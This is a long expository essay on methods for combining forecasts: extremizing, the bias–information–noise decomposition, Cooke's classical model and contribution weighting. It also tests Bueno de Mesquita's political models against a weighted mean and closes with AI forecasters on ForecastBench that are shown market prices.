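If the clues are independent, the average is too close to 50%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the three together give odds of 2.33³ = 12.7, or a probability of 93%. Extremizing the average with *a* = 3 gives the same answer. But if all three forecasters saw the same clue, the right answer is 70%, and the rule still produces 93%. Extremizing improves the expected Brier score by 0.05 in the first case and worsens it by 0.05 in the second. The best value of *a* depends on how much evidence the panel's forecasters share, and nobody can choose it from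 the three reports alone because they are the same in both cases.

Extremizing, which moves an average forecast closer to 0 or 1, helps less when the panel is better connected. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, presumably because its members have already told each other what they know.

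Random error is a second reason to extremize. A forecaster who means to say 99% can err much further downward than upward, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. They should not affect the median in the same way, so Baron and colleagues were surprised that extremizing also improved the median's score, from 0.184 to 0.153 for the self-rated nonexperts. This gain fits their view that people give less extreme forecasts when they know they lack information.

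The usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and three forecasters with independent evidence each raise this to 20%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so all of it together implies a probability of 56%. The usual formula with *a* = 3 turns their 20% into 1.5%. Extremizing should instead move a forecast away from what the forecasters believed before they saw their separate evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that extremizing can also improve forecasts of quantities, for which 50% has no meaning.

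### Bias, information and noise

Two rules can improve the Brier score by the same amount for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a model, BIN, that divides an improvement among changes in bias, information and noise. It illustrates these three sources with forecasters who estimate the chance that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times.

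- Bias is a consistent error in one direction. A forecaster who sees the first toss, but thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, says 0% after tails and 60% after heads. These forecasts average 30%, when two heads come up only 25% of the time.
- Information is variation that follows the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss and knows that the coin is fair says 0% or 50%.
- Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a forecaster sees one of the two tosses and an unrelated toss, and believes that these are the two that count. This person says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The forecasts average 25%, as they should, but a quarter of them are completely wrong.

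In this example, information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise is the variance of the forecasts minus that covariance. The expected Brier score is then

variance of the outcome + bias² + noise − information.

The variance of the outcome is 0.1875, which is also the score of a forecaster who sees nothing and says 25% every time. The forecaster who sees the first toss has 0.0625 of information and no noise, and scores 0.125. The forecaster misled by the unrelated toss has the same information but 0.125 of noise, and scores 0.25, which is worse than saying 25% every time.

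The full model makes a similar split on a different scale, and its division of credit depends on two assumptions. The first is that an event results from many signals that add up to a normally distributed total, and happens if that total is above zero. The second is that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew and corrected for them, nobody could detect either from the forecasts.

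Training, teamwork and elite teams were changes to the project's inputs, and in the model, noise reduction accounted for most of the improvement they brought. This was true even of the training, which was meant to correct biases.

Satopää and colleagues then used the model to compare aggregation rules. For untrained forecasters, simple averaging gained 0.05, which the model splits into a gain of 0.07 from less noise and a loss of 0.02 from more bias and less information. The probit average reduced noise without adding much bias. A more complicated Bayesian rule, which is designed to estimate how much of the disagreement reflects separate evidence, got about half of its improvement from less noise and the rest from less bias and more information.

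Prediction markets improved on individual forecasts more than any rule that had not been tuned on past outcomes, and they gained the most information. But the traders were different people from the forecasters whose answers the rules combined, and they placed bets instead of stating probabilities, so the markets' lead may come from the inputs as well as the method.

When a crowd consisted almost entirely of teammates, the Bayesian rule did worse than the probit average, because teammates had already shared their evidence and their remaining disagreements were mostly noise. Long before an event, the Bayesian rule gained more from reducing bias than from combining evidence. Closer to the event, it gained more from combining evidence, as news came out that only some forecasters had noticed.

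In these results, recalibration adds "information" in the model's special sense of the word, although it would add no information in an encompassing regression. For example, stretching forecasts of 40% and 60% to 20% and 80% triples their covariance with the outcomes but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts unequally, based on a test. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field, typically about 14, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If those percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th.

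*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* sets out the scoring. With *N* questions, *s* for the actual share of true values in each interval and *p* for the expected share, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and finds the probability of a result at least this large if the expert's percentiles were accurate. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff, and the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

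The classical model weights each expert by the product of a calibration score and an information score, and calibration has much the larger effect. Suppose that, of ten true values, one falls below an expert's range, one falls above it and four fall in each of the two middle intervals. That expert's calibration score is 0.83. A second expert gives ranges so narrow that three values fall below, three fall above and two fall in each middle interval, and scores 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets more than 200 times the weight. In the study of Asian carp in Lake Erie, one of the eleven experts received all the weight. The classical model can therefore amount to choosing the best expert, and it uses an extra input, the calibration questions, that an equal-weight average doesn't.

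Early tests scored the combined forecast on the same questions that had set the weights. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this makes the method look better than it is, and that a fair test uses questions left out of the weighting. Such tests have had mixed results. According to the carp supplement, Lin and Cheng left out one question at a time and found in 2008 that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights in 28 studies, but in 2009 the same procedure showed no significant difference in 40. Defenders of the classical model reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the model, because it raises the weight of the experts who did badly on the omitted question and then tests the forecast on that question.

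Eggstaff and colleagues (2013) split the calibration questions of 62 studies in every possible way, rather than omitting one question at a time. They set the weights on one part and scored them on the other. Performance weights scored higher in 45 of the 62 studies, which is good evidence that they help. Their combined score was typically 2.46 times as high, but that ratio is harder to interpret. It doesn't mean that the errors were 2.46 times smaller, because the score includes a probability that can change by a factor of hundreds when a few values fall outside a range.

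Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compares actual errors. In 40 panels with at least ten experts each, averaging the experts' middle estimates was barely better than picking an expert at random. For a partly different set of 49 panels, Cooke gives the average error as a multiple of the true value:

| Way of combining the same experts | Average error |
|---|---|
| Mean of the experts' middle estimates | 1,472.3 |
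| Median of their combined distributions, equal weights | 3.8 |
| Median of their combined distributions, performance weights | 2.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes before anyone uses unequal weights, and much of it probably comes from using a median instead of a mean. If three experts estimate 1, 2 and 1,000, the mean is 334, but the median of their combined distributions will be close to 2. A fair baseline would therefore include the plain median of the experts' middle estimates, which needs no percentiles or calibration questions. The averages also depend heavily on a few enormous misses, some on quantities close to zero. Performance weights account for the drop from 3.8 to 2.2, but this may overstate their benefit, because the questions with known answers, on which errors are measured, are also the ones used to set the weights.

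### Weights without a test

Cooke's approach is less practical for yes-or-no events, because measuring skill takes far more calibration questions with single probabilities than with percentiles. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) asked whether other signs of skill could replace those questions. They compared 21 rules, including ones that gave more weight to people who stated narrower ranges, changed their minds after discussion, gave more varied reasons or did well on a quiz.

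Hanea and colleagues could run all 21 rules on only one set of judgements, in which 25 people estimated whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would replicate. They ran 15 rules on forecasts of 155 world events, and six on a sample of 304 questions from the Good Judgment Project. An extremized mean was the best or nearly the best on at least three of four measures in each data set, while the simple mean was among the worst on at least two. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15 in the first set, 0.09 to 0.10 in the second and 0.06 to 0.08 in the third, and the researchers did not consider any of the differences significant. With a standard deviation of 0.10 per question, even the full gap of 0.04 in the first set would take about 49 questions to detect, and they had 25. They couldn't say whether collecting quiz answers and other extra information was worth the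 trouble.

They were more definite that extremizing works when the simple mean is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was more than 84% of the time in all three data sets. Where a panel is often on the wrong side, extremizing makes its mistakes worse.

### Credit for one member of the crowd

Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, measure a forecaster's contribution by how much the crowd's score changes when they leave that person out. In their example, nine people give a 20% chance to an event that happens, and their mean has a Brier score of 0.64. A tenth says 70%, which raises the mean to 25% and improves the score to 0.5625. The tenth person's contribution on this question is the difference, 0.0775.

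The least accurate forecaster in a group can also make a positive contribution. Suppose two events both happen. Nine people who read the same newsletter say 90% for the first and 30% for the second, so each has an average Brier score of 0.25. A tenth, who doesn't read it, says 20% and 90%, and scores 0.325. The mean forecast of the nine scores 0.25, but the mean of all ten scores 0.219, because the tenth person gives the second event a much higher probability. Leaving out any one of the nine would improve the score slightly, to 0.216, so each of them makes a negative contribution despite being more accurate than the tenth. The nine still help as a group, since the tenth alone would score 0.325.

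To see why, let *C* be the average squared error of the nine-person mean, *D* that of the newcomer, and *M* the average product of their errors. Adding the newcomer improves the score if

D + 18M < 19C.

The newcomer's own inaccuracy counts once, and the overlap between their errors and the crowd's counts 18 times. Here *M* is only 0.075, so the left side is 1.675 and the right is 4.75.

Budescu and Chen tested weights based on contributions with 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten of 104 questions about current events. They always calculated the weights without the question they were scoring. These are their results, converted to the usual Brier scale:

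| Rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.163 |
| Weights from each person's own accuracy | 0.227 |
| The same, but only for the best performers | 0.199 |
| Equal weights for positive contributors only | 0.135 |
| Contribution weights for positive contributors only | 0.117 |

Weighting people by their own accuracy worked much worse than weighting them equally. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose their own questions, so a good score could just mean that someone had answered easy ones. A contribution score instead compares each person with the rest of the crowd on the same question. About 60% of the gain came from choosing whom to keep and 40% from the weights, which fits the combination puzzle.

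The method also worked on 90 later questions, improving the score from 0.164 to 0.121. It did better than equal weights on 71 of them. On the 16 economic questions it did worse, at 0.214 against 0.163. When the researchers replaced the volunteers' answers with random numbers, the gain disappeared, which suggests the method was identifying real, lasting differences between people. The published version, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, extends the test to almost 200 events and finds similar results with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

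A person can make a positive contribution to a crowd's score without having independent knowledge. Suppose nine people say 70% about events that happen 90% of the time, and a tenth copies them but rounds every forecast up to 100%. The crowd's Brier score improves from 0.130 to 0.119, although the tenth person knows nothing the others don't. Extremizing the crowd's mean would have improved the score more. To tell whether a contribution comes from independent knowledge or only from this extremizing effect, an analyst can recalibrate the mean with and without the person and see whether leaving them out still makes the score worse.

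## Bueno de Mesquita's political forecasts

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita asks experts to describe the people or governments who will shape a decision, rather than to make their own forecasts, which the rules in the previous section combine. A model built on game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, then calculates what those people or governments will decide. A 2007 profile republished by the Hoover Institution, where he is a senior fellow, credits him with more than 2,000 accurate predictions. In 1984 he predicted that Khamenei and Rafsanjani would lead Iran together after the death of its ruler, Ayatollah Khomeini, who had already chosen a different successor. Specialists on Iran ridiculed the forecast, which came true five years later.

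Bueno de Mesquita's work is an unusually good test case for assigning credit because he has argued with his critics about how much his model adds and has run both his models and a simple average on the same expert data.

### What the experts supply

The experts list everyone with a stake in the decision and estimate three or four numbers for each of these actors.

- *Position* is the outcome that the actor currently argues for, as a point on a scale from 0 to 100. In negotiations over a chemical, 0 might mean no restrictions and 100 a complete ban.
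- *Influence* is how far the actor could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could.
- *Salience* is how high a priority the issue is for the actor.
- *Flexibility*, which only the newer of his two main models uses, is how much the actor values reaching an agreement compared with holding firm. An actor at 0 refuses any compromise, and one at 100 will accept any outcome.

The model's inputs don't have to come from specialists. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) mentions in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that some of his published forecasts used estimates students had compiled from internet searches. He reports that the forecasts about Pakistan were quite accurate. It is therefore possible to test the model by swapping students' estimates for specialists' and comparing the resulting forecasts.

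### What the models do with the estimates

The older model, which dates from the 1980s, looks at every pair of actors and asks whether one of them, A, would gain by challenging the other, B, to adopt A's position. It treats B's salience, *s*, as the probability that B resists. If B resists, A wins with a probability *p* that depends on the two sides' power, including the support they expect from others. For A, the expected value of a challenge is

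(1 − s) × (value of winning) + s × [p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing)].

If *s* is 0.4, *p* is 0.7, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, a challenge is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The model compares this with the value of leaving B alone. If left alone, B may stay put or move toward the middle of the debate, which can help or hurt A depending on where A stands. The model repeats the calculation from B's side and also estimates how each sees the other's choices, making four calculations for every pair.

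The newer model replaces the single challenge with a longer game.

1. Each actor decides whether to make a proposal to each of the others. The other actor can accept it, make a counter-offer or try to coerce the proposer, who can then resist or back down. With ten actors there are 90 such games in every round, because the model plays each pair in both directions.
2. Nobody knows whether an opponent prefers coercion to compromise, or would fight back if coerced. The actors start by giving each possibility a 50% chance and revise these beliefs by Bayes' rule as the game goes on.
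3. The model discards proposals that are not credible. A proposal counts if its target would give in to coercion, or if its distance from the target's position is smaller than the target's flexibility. Suppose the possible policies run from 0 to 100, and an actor at 20 has a flexibility of 30. A proposal of 45 is then credible, but a proposal of 60 counts only if the actor would give in to coercion.
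4. Each actor moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received, where the weights are influence times salience.
5. The rounds continue until another one would leave the actors worse off on average. The forecast is the weighted mean of all the credible proposals in the last round, smoothed with the rounds next to it.

Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that parts of the method are arbitrary rules of thumb, including the rule for when to stop. He also chose rules for estimating the costs of conflict and for changing each actor's influence, salience and flexibility between rounds, but the article doesn't give them, so anyone who wants to rerun the forecasts needs the software. He has put versions of the newer model online. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith of Australia's defence science agency tried to work out the basis for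 the older model's claims of accuracy.

The forecast is a weighted mean of the positions after all the proposals and threats. This is the most useful detail for assigning credit because it suggests an obvious baseline, which is the same weighted mean calculated from the positions the experts supplied, before any bargaining.

### The CIA's comparison with its own analysts

The best-known evidence for the older model comes from Stanley Feder, a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council for twenty years. In the Hoover Institution's profile, Feder says he tested the model on "scores of issues", always before the events happened, and found it accurate 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita cites a much larger number of cases, more than 1,700, but admits that the 90% is hard to interpret because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

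*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reports results from a 1995 chapter by Feder, who said a forecast hit the target if it pointed in the right direction and hit the bull's-eye if it was exactly right. The model and the experts who supplied its data both hit the target about 90% of the time. The model hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. When the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right.

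The claim about disagreements can't apply to the direction of events if the model and the experts were each right on exactly 90% of the same questions, because each would then have been right equally often when they disagreed. Either the 90% is rounded or, more likely, Feder meant disagreements about the precise outcome.

If the gap in bull's-eyes is real, the experts' estimates contained more information than the experts used in their own forecasts, because the model had no other source. The models of the judge described earlier did something similar with psychologists' ratings. But the gap may partly reflect how the CIA's analysts wrote. Feder complained that their analyses were vague even when right. A model has to produce a number, whereas an analyst can write that a government will probably make some concessions. If the CIA had asked its analysts to mark a point on the same scale, they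 might have hit the bull's-eye more often without any model.

### Green's and Tetlock's objections

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that the model should have to beat the experts who supply its data, and that the two did equally well in Feder's figures. Green's own studies compared game theorists with people who acted out the parties to a conflict, and he concluded in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) that role-playing was the better method. Bueno de Mesquita correctly replied that Green had quoted the 90% figure and left out the bull's-eyes.

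Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, reviewed a book by Bueno de Mesquita in *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009). He called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive but argued that beating individual experts is no great feat. Averaging experts' forecasts routinely does that too, so the model might be achieving no more than an average would.

Feder's figures are compatible with this. Suppose that on 10% of questions all the experts share a mistaken idea and miss by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. On the rest, their estimates scatter independently around the right answer with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a bull's-eye means coming within 4.3 points, one expert will hit it on 30% of all questions, and the mean of five experts will hit it on 60%. Both will come within 30 points on 90%. Real experts share more of their errors than this, so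 averaging would probably improve accuracy less. Still, a plain mean could in principle have produced the whole pattern, and none of the reported results includes a score for one.

Tetlock also raised the problem of base rates, since a forecaster who always says it won't rain in Phoenix will usually be right. Some of Bueno de Mesquita's successes are open to this objection. In 2004 the Pentagon asked him whether al-Qaeda would attack the United States before the presidential election. He correctly said no, but someone who gave that answer before every election would also have been right that year. The CIA's list also includes questions without such an easy answer, such as who would succeed Khomeini, when Brazil would hold its presidential election, and what Pakistan would do about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. The model therefore probably didn't succeed only by predicting the obvious,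 but the list doesn't show how well the obvious answers would have scored.

### A test on the spread of democracy

In reply to Tetlock, Bueno de Mesquita argues that beating experts matters in practice because governments and companies still rely on them. He also offers comparisons with other methods. The first uses democracy scores for about 100 countries, from 0 (most autocratic) to 100 (most democratic). He gave the newer model data from 1980 and treated each round of bargaining as one year. The baseline was a forecast that no country's score would change.

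Between 1981 and 1990, the model's average error was 16 points and the baseline's was 8. The model then had the smaller error, with 20 points against 26 in the 1990s and 19 against 29 from 2001 to 2008. It also correctly predicted whether a country would change at all in 90 of 98 cases, while predicting change every time would have been right in 72. This is good evidence against the suggestion that the model gets its hits by constantly raising false alarms.

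The test is a weaker answer to the argument about averaging. A no-change forecast makes no use of the other countries' positions. In Bueno de Mesquita's published data, the mean of the countries' 1980 scores, weighted by influence and salience, is about 70, far above the score of a typical dictatorship. A rule that moved every country part of the way toward that mean would therefore also have predicted the spread of democracy, but he didn't test such a rule. Although the model used only data from 1980, he ran it long after the Cold War had ended, when he already knew the outcome. The inputs came from economic statistics and formulas, so the test provides no evidence about the value of experts.

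### The weighted mean and the European Union

European Union decisions allow a more direct comparison because several teams ran their models on the same data, which cover 162 issues. Researchers collected the data by interviewing people who knew the legislation well, many of whom had worked on it. As Slapin describes in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014), the interviewers asked them to identify the most disputed issues and to place each government, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

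Christopher Achen, one of the project's editors, compared the models with a formula that contains no bargaining at all:

forecast = Σ (influence × salience × position) / Σ (influence × salience).

Suppose three governments hold positions of 20, 50 and 90, and their influence multiplied by their salience comes to 9,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The weighted mean is 510,000 / 14,000 = 36.4, below the unweighted mean of 53.3, because the government at 20 is powerful and cares about the issue. In *Evaluating political decision-making models* (2006), Achen found that this formula did at least about as well as any model in the project. Bueno de Mesquita's older model had done best in a smaller test on European decisions in 1994 but did poorly on the new data.

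He objects that the formula takes its variables from the theories behind the complicated models. That's fair, and whoever decided to ask about influence and salience deserves credit, just as Dawes gave experts credit for knowing what to look at. But that credit doesn't extend to the game-theoretic calculations that the model then runs on the numbers.

Achen's average also differs from the one Tetlock had in mind, which was the mean of several experts' forecasts of the outcome. Achen instead averaged the actors' positions, as experts described them. To test Tetlock's version, the interviewers would have had to ask each expert for a forecast before the decision.

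In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita published results for his newer model and for the weighted mean, each calculated under two assumptions about governments' influence. In the "mixed" version, which follows the original project, governments have equal influence when a decision must be unanimous, and influence based on their voting power when a majority is enough. In the "equal" version, they always have equal influence, which he considers more realistic for a body as cooperative as the EU.

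| Issues and influence | Newer model: median error | Weighted mean: median error | Newer model: mean error | Weighted mean: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 162, equal | 12.7 | 14.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| All 162, mixed | 16.2 | 14.0 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| 111 new issues, equal | 12.9 | 14.5 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| 111 new issues, mixed | 18.9 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| 37 with no existing policy, equal | 8.2 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
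| 37 with no existing policy, mixed | 8.2 | 8.5 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

On all 162 issues with equal influence, the model's median error is slightly lower than the weighted mean's (12.7 against 14.4), but its average error is slightly higher because its large misses are a little larger. With mixed influence, the weighted mean is better on both measures. The lower median could be cited in the model's favour, but it depends on the equal-influence setting, which the modeller preferred and which, he notes, generally fits the outcomes better.

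On 63 of the 162 issues, the equal-influence version of the model gave the same forecast as the weighted mean, so modelling the proposals and threats changed nothing. For the other 99, Bueno de Mesquita ran a regression that selects the forecasts that best explain the outcomes. It dropped his model and kept the weighted mean. On the 26 issues that had no existing policy and where the two forecasts differed, it kept only the model. The procedure resembles the encompassing test, but it may drop a useful forecast merely because it is similar to a slightly better one.

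A version of the Nash bargaining solution did better than both, and performed best in Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010). The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the actors' gains from an agreement, and this version also takes account of salience. Bueno de Mesquita reports that its mean error on the full set was 19.5. So the weighted mean isn't the most accurate forecast that expert data of this kind can produce, although the Nash solution behaves much like an average of the actors' positions.

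### Were the subsets a fair choice?

Bueno de Mesquita doesn't regard the full set of issues as a proper test of his model, which describes actors who pressure each other and may use threats. But EU governments meet repeatedly and often trade a concession on one issue for support on another. He argues that real confrontation is more likely where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, as with 37 issues. The set of 111 new issues applies the same idea more loosely.

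The reason is sensible and comes from a theory he had published long before. The results also fit it, at least with equal influence. The model did better than the weighted mean on the 37 issues where he expected it to, but worse on the other 125. Its mean error on those 125 was about 24.5, against 23.4 for the weighted mean, as calculated from the figures for all 162 issues and for the 37.

But he already knew the outcomes when he chose the subsets, and a theory about confrontation could have justified other subsets. He also split the issues into four groups by legislative procedure and voting rule, though he found these groups less relevant to his theory. With equal influence, the model's mean error was lower than the weighted mean's in only one of the four groups, by 0.1. With mixed influence, the model's mean error on the 37 issues was no longer lower than the weighted mean's. The subsets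 are a good reason to test the model on new disputes that involve open threats, with the rule for including them fixed in advance, but they are not enough to show that it beats the weighted mean in such disputes.

### The nine issues with flexibility data

The experts hadn't estimated flexibility for any of the 162 issues, so Bueno de Mesquita set it to 50 for every player. On nine other EU issues, for which he had real estimates, the newer model had a mean error of 8.9 and a median error of 7.7, compared with 11.8 and 12.5 for the weighted mean. The older model, which doesn't use flexibility, had a mean error of 21.5.

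He then reran the newer model on the same nine issues with flexibility set to 50. These are the mean errors, laid out as a two-by-two test:

| Mean error on nine issues | Without flexibility data | With flexibility data |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 11.8 | not reported |
| Newer model | 21.9 | 8.9 |

The model's advantage of 2.9 points depends on experts' estimates of flexibility, which the average did not use. Without them, the model was about 10 points worse than the average. (The 21.9 is for mixed influence. With equal influence it was 22.2.) The results on the nine issues therefore support the claim that these estimates are valuable to this model, but they can't show that the game uses expert estimates better than an average does.

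The missing score, for an average that also uses flexibility, would show whether the game deserves credit. Such an average could give stubborn actors more weight. Suppose that in the earlier example the governments at 20, 50 and 90 have flexibilities of 80, 50 and 10. If we multiply each weight by 100 minus the actor's flexibility, the forecast rises from 36.4 to 53.5, because the stubborn government at 90 gains weight relative to the powerful but flexible one at 20. If a formula like this had a mean error of 8.9 or less on the nine issues, the game would deserve no credit for its result on them. If the error stayed at 11.8, the game would deserve credit for the 2.9-point reduction, and flexibility would be useful only in combination with the game.

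Setting everyone's flexibility to 50 is also a harsh way to remove an input, because the model still uses the number and so works with false information, while the weighted mean only has less information. A different constant might have done less damage. But the older model, which never needed flexibility, did just as badly at 21.5, which suggests that the choice of 50 isn't the only problem.

Nine issues are very few for this comparison. The errors had standard deviations of 8.1 for the model and 9.8 for the weighted mean, so the difference of 2.9 between their average errors would be statistically significant only if the two sets of errors had a correlation above about 0.93. If the correlation were 0.5, an analyst would need about 77 issues for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

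It is also uncertain how much removing flexibility harms accuracy. With mixed influence, removing it raised the median error only from 7.7 to 10.1, still better than the weighted mean's 12.5, but raised the mean error to 21.9 and the standard deviation to 30.8. Those figures would fit a single miss of almost 100 points and an average error of about 12 on the other eight issues. One or two issues could therefore account for much of the apparent value of flexibility, although with equal influence, removing it raised the median error to 16.0.

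### Can bad inputs explain a model's failure?

A defender of complicated models can argue that the models failed because the expert data were poor. Bueno de Mesquita notes that three quarters of the 162 outcomes are multiples of ten, which suggests that the experts used a crude scale. He adds that such errors affect every model. But they could affect some models more than others.

Slapin tested this by simulation, using two simpler models. In the first, the Parliament or the Commission makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the Council, which represents the governments. The proposer can push the outcome to the point where the Council barely prefers it to the existing policy. In the second, the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution. Slapin used the take-it-or-leave-it model to generate 150 issues, added random errors to all the positions and outcomes, and checked which model appeared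 to explain the results better. He repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error.

The true model won every run when the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale, 77% of runs when it was 4 points, and fewer than 2% when it was 8.

The wrong model forecasts better because it works much like an average, in which errors partly cancel. Suppose the existing policy is at 0, the Council is at 30 and the Parliament is at 90. The Council is 30 points from the existing policy, so it will accept anything up to 60, which is also the midpoint between the two sides. If an expert wrongly puts the Council at 38, the take-it-or-leave-it forecast rises to 76, but the midpoint rises only to 64. With errors of 8 points in the positions, the average miss was about 14 for the true model's forecast and 9 for the Nash solution's.

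Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, accept that such errors matter but dispute Slapin's conclusion. Slapin had drawn the Council's positions from 0 to 60 and the other side's from 40 to 100, which they consider unrealistic. When they simulated positions closer to the EU evidence, a model based on legislative procedure still made the best forecasts if it was true, even with large errors. They therefore think bad data are unlikely to explain why the procedural models didn't win. They dispute how to simulate European politics, but Slapin's arithmetic still holds, so a method that magnifies errors can forecast worse than an average even when its theory is correct.

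Neither simulation included Bueno de Mesquita's model, which could either reduce or amplify errors in the experts' estimates. It takes weighted means in every round, and these should cancel some errors. But it also has sharp thresholds. For example, a proposal of 49 to an actor at 20 is credible if the actor's flexibility is 30. If an expert puts the flexibility at 28, the model may discard the proposal, which would change the rest of the bargaining.

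Bueno de Mesquita already reruns his models with randomly varied inputs to put a 95% range around a forecast. The same approach could show how sensitive the newer model is to errors in its inputs. An analyst would add errors of 2, 4 and 8 points to the experts' estimates on past issues, run both the model and the weighted mean, and compare how fast their forecast errors grow. If the model's errors grew much faster, better data might make it more accurate than the weighted mean, and a client with exceptionally good experts might have reason to buy it. A client with ordinary experts would still do better with the weighted mean, even if the theory behind the model were true.

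## AI forecasters that are shown a market price

An AI forecaster is usually a language model that reads a question about the future and answers with a probability. Researchers often include the current prediction market price in the prompt. The price is an input, like the positions that experts gave Bueno de Mesquita, but it is already a forecast, so it can serve as a baseline without any averaging. The *pass-through score* is the score the AI would have earned by submitting the price unchanged. If the price has a Brier score of 0.08 and the AI scores 0.10, the AI has made a good forecast worse, even though its score is much better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

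In 2026, many people repeated the claim that AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters. Much of the evidence for it comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark in which half of the questions come with a market price.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due, so no model can have learned them in training. A new round starts every two weeks. Each round now has two kinds of question, with 250 of each, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger).

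- *Dataset questions* come from templates and public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its average for the previous year. These questions have no market price.
- *Market questions* come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Some of these sites pool people's forecasts and take no bets, but ForecastBench treats the crowd's probability as a price either way.

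The organisers record the price of every market question ten days before the forecasts are due. Entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard receive that price and may use any tools. A separate "baseline" leaderboard is for models with neither prices nor tools.

In the original design by Karger and colleagues, until a market question resolves, the system scores each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's price. This favours forecasters who copy the market. If the price moves from 30% to 32%, someone who copied the 30% is penalised only 0.0004, while someone with good reason to say 90% is penalised 0.336 until the question resolves in their favour.

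The second use is an adjustment for difficulty, which is necessary because entrants join in different rounds and answer different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, sets out how it works on the tournament leaderboard. The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative number means that the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then converts it to a scale called the Brier Index:

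index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where *C* is the average Brier score of the due-date prices. An index of 50 is equivalent to always saying 50%, and 100 is perfect foresight. In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769.

Superforecasters have taken part only once, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them for nine days and gave each one 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, averaged over dataset and market questions. The best AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the market prices in its prompt and 0.136 without them. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times, so the whole improvement came from the market questions, where the prices cut its score from 0.133 to 0.107.

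### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time.

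A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, since having too few questions can also produce one. The institute wrote that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead but could shift as more questions resolve. It also pointed out that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable every month. On market questions, for example, the comparison assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024.

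Cassi also overtook the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement. In April, the superforecasters led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By August, Cassi led them by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' drop of nearly five points doesn't reflect worse forecasting, because their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the drop to *C*, which rose by 37% as harder questions resolved.

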